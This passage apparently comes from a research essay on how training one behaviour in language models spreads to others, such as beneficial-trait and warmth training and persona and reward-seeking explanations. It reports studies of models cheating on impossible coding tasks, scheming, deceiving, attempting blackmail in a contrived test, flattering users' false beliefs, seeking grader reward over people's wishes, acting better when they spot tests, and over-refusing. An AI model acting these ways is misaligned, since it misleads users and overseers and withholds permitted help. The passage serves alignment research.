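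A second experiment is a stricter test of whether good behaviour spreads, because its extra training conversations were all about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from .136 to .400. In the reverse experiment, a model whose extra training excluded health and science improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice.

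Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the beneficial traits in conversations involving difficult moral and medical situations, which improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten results improved significantly, so training on those situations was not enough by itself.

The trait-trained model refused more often than the ordinary model, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment tests and 40.0% versus 7.0% on a test of emotional reliance on AI. Some of the gains may therefore reflect greater caution rather than better judgement.

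To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model was better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11.0 points. But seven of the 20 tests measure traits from the training, and the average gain on the other 13 was 6.1 points. The gains also differed a lot from test to test. The model improved by only 0.2 points on scheming and 1.1 points on one test of deception, and it got 0.3 points worse on another. Its refusals increased by 6 to 10 percentage points on these three tests, so refusing may explain much of any improvement there. On the impossible programming tasks, its refusals fell and its score rose by 21.8 points, so refusing more often can't explain that gain.

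The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better during them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used real conversations or other data from users, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of those, but by only 3.6 points on average. It also scored 7.1 points higher on a difficult programming benchmark and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions, so the training affected more than moral behaviour. A habit of checking its work, for example, could improve both honesty and programming.

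In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models and their own data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that good behaviour will spread equally far in every model.

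### Warmth training

Training that improves one good quality can worsen another. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on the results, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates rose by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points, with an average increase of 7.43 points.

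When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Most of that gap also appeared when users stated no belief, so only about four points are specific to sycophancy. The gap reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad, even though most of the questions had nothing to do with feelings.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warm style was responsible, not the extra training. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, with one exception, did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. In these models, warmth training changed accuracy and sycophancy but not refusal.

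A single axis from badly behaved to well behaved can't easily explain this pattern. Many developers want both warmth and accuracy, yet training for warmth reduced accuracy. An axis from frank to agreeable would fit better, although the rewriting may have helped create the connection between warmth and lower accuracy. If the warmer versions softened corrections even slightly, the models could have learned that a warm assistant doesn't contradict people.

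### Three explanations

The first explanation is that one disposition controls many behaviours, and training on any of them changes that disposition. If so, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test of a common cause applies to training, and any two training runs should change all the behaviours in the same proportions. For example, if training on health improves honesty twice as much as fairness, training on law should too.

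OpenAI's results are compatible with a broad disposition but don't test these proportions. Beneficial-trait training raises accuracy and refusal together, while warmth training raises warmth, lowers accuracy and leaves refusal unchanged. At least two dispositions would be needed to explain both patterns.

The second explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each later training example is evidence of what sort of character the Assistant is. Behaviours change together because the same characters tend to show them in human writing.

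For example, suppose 1% of the possible characters are malicious. If nobody asks for flawed code, a malicious character writes it half the time and any other character 1% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

(.01 × .5) / (.01 × .5 + .99 × .01) = .34

After two examples, the probability that the character is malicious is .96. But if the user explicitly asks for flawed code, and both malicious and benign characters usually comply, the example is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at .01. These numbers are invented, but the real result is similar. Training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment when the prompts ask for it.

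The persona selection model also explains changes unrelated to good or bad behaviour. After training on old-fashioned names for birds, one model gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. A general alignment axis would not predict this. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model set its own rewards in 60 training runs. The runs used the same prompts in the same order but ended with quite different personas, most of them fairly consistent. This was a toy project, but it suggests that training can move a model towards many characters, not just up or down one scale.

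The weakness of the persona selection model is its flexibility. A model that gives contradictory answers about 3 + 5 doesn't resemble any normal character, but Marks and colleagues attribute this to a poor simulation of the Assistant. They may be right, but they need to specify in advance which failures would count against the theory. They also say they are unsure how completely it explains AI behaviour. Similarity between training and test prompts may also explain some of the spread without any persona. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* finds that the overlap between activations on training prompts and on test prompts could explain detailed differences in alignment scores after narrow training.

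The third explanation is that many separate behaviours improve because similar graders reward them. If graders in health, law and education all prefer answers that admit uncertainty, the Price equation implies that such answers will become more common in all three. The model may also learn to work out what a grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a formal measure of which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that making training more varied without adding computing power favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model.

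A model that sought reward could appear to have a general disposition to behave well, because it would behave well wherever it expected good behaviour to score highly. To distinguish the two, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and other people wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's wishes more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect, so this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking.

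Graders can't be the whole explanation, because emergent misalignment also occurs when a model learns to imitate fixed examples, with no grader. The persona selection model explains these cases better, and it also explains why the wording of a prompt can stop the misalignment from spreading. The evidence from OpenAI's experiment is less clear. Rewarding honest medical answers may have changed the Assistant's character, but it may also have taught habits, such as admitting failure, that are useful in programming too.

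### Axes that developers make

Under all three explanations, developers can create axes by deciding which behaviours to reward together. Suppose flattery and refusal correlate at .47 across today's models, each with a variance of 1. In the next generation, some companies train their models to flatter more and refuse less, while others do the reverse. If this adds .47 to the variance of each behaviour, the covariance becomes .47 − .47 = 0, and the correlation no longer shows a general tendency to play safe. If companies instead trained both behaviours in the same direction but to different degrees, and this added 1 to each variance, the correlation would rise to 1.47 / 2, or about .74.

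In one experiment, training may have weakened the link between bad medical advice and general misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one before any reinforcement learning and one after training on the beneficial traits. The first model's scores fell by .35 on a health benchmark and .36 on a general test of misalignment. The second model's health score fell almost as much, by .31, but its score on the misalignment test fell by only .08. However, the second model had also had a great deal of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the training on beneficial traits may not explain the difference.

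Unrelated traits can also occur together because models inherit them from the same source. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on another model's answers. It tended to be confused about the date and to attempt blackmail in one contrived test. They trace both traits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the traits, while leaving those prompts out did not. An evaluator who compared many models might find that date confusion correlates with blackmail and invent a disposition to explain it, even though the correlation would vanish once developers changed teachers.

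A behaviour can also stop being a useful axis when developers reward a new kind of answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues give the example of a user who is stopping a benzodiazepine (a sedative) alone at home and asks only for calming films. The ordinary model suggests some films. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist, and suggests films in case the user is already under supervision. Neither response is a refusal, so a count of refusals would not distinguish them. If most models learned to respond like the trait-trained one, refusal rates would vary less between them, and a customer could learn little about how carefully each model handles risk from an axis based on those rates.

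Some internal structure may be more durable. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped personality traits inside aligned models and versions corrupted by narrow training, and found that the arrangement of the traits remained highly stable. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot without much changing how its internal directions relate to one another. But brief further training is a weak test of whether the arrangement would survive in a new generation of models trained from scratch.

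Developers can choose which traits to train without believing those traits are fundamental. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their traits are not meant as "a complete or canonical decomposition of alignment or beneficial behavior". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the current vocabulary for describing language models is poor and that a better one might correspond more closely to how training changes them.

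Training experiments could supply such a vocabulary, but they don't solve the rotation problem. If several dispositions are involved, different sets of axes can reproduce the same table of training effects, just as they can reproduce the same correlations. To settle on one set, a researcher must also assume something else, for example that each run changes only one disposition.

A developer may not need to know whether honesty is a basic trait to predict what another round of honesty training will do. It can use the measured effects of earlier honesty training. A company could give each new generation of models the same small amount of training on honesty alone, then on each other trait alone, and compare the resulting changes across the same set of tests. If training on a trait changed the test results in the same proportions in each generation, that pattern of changes would be a dependable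 axis for the company's models. Otherwise, the company would have to measure the side effects of its training again.
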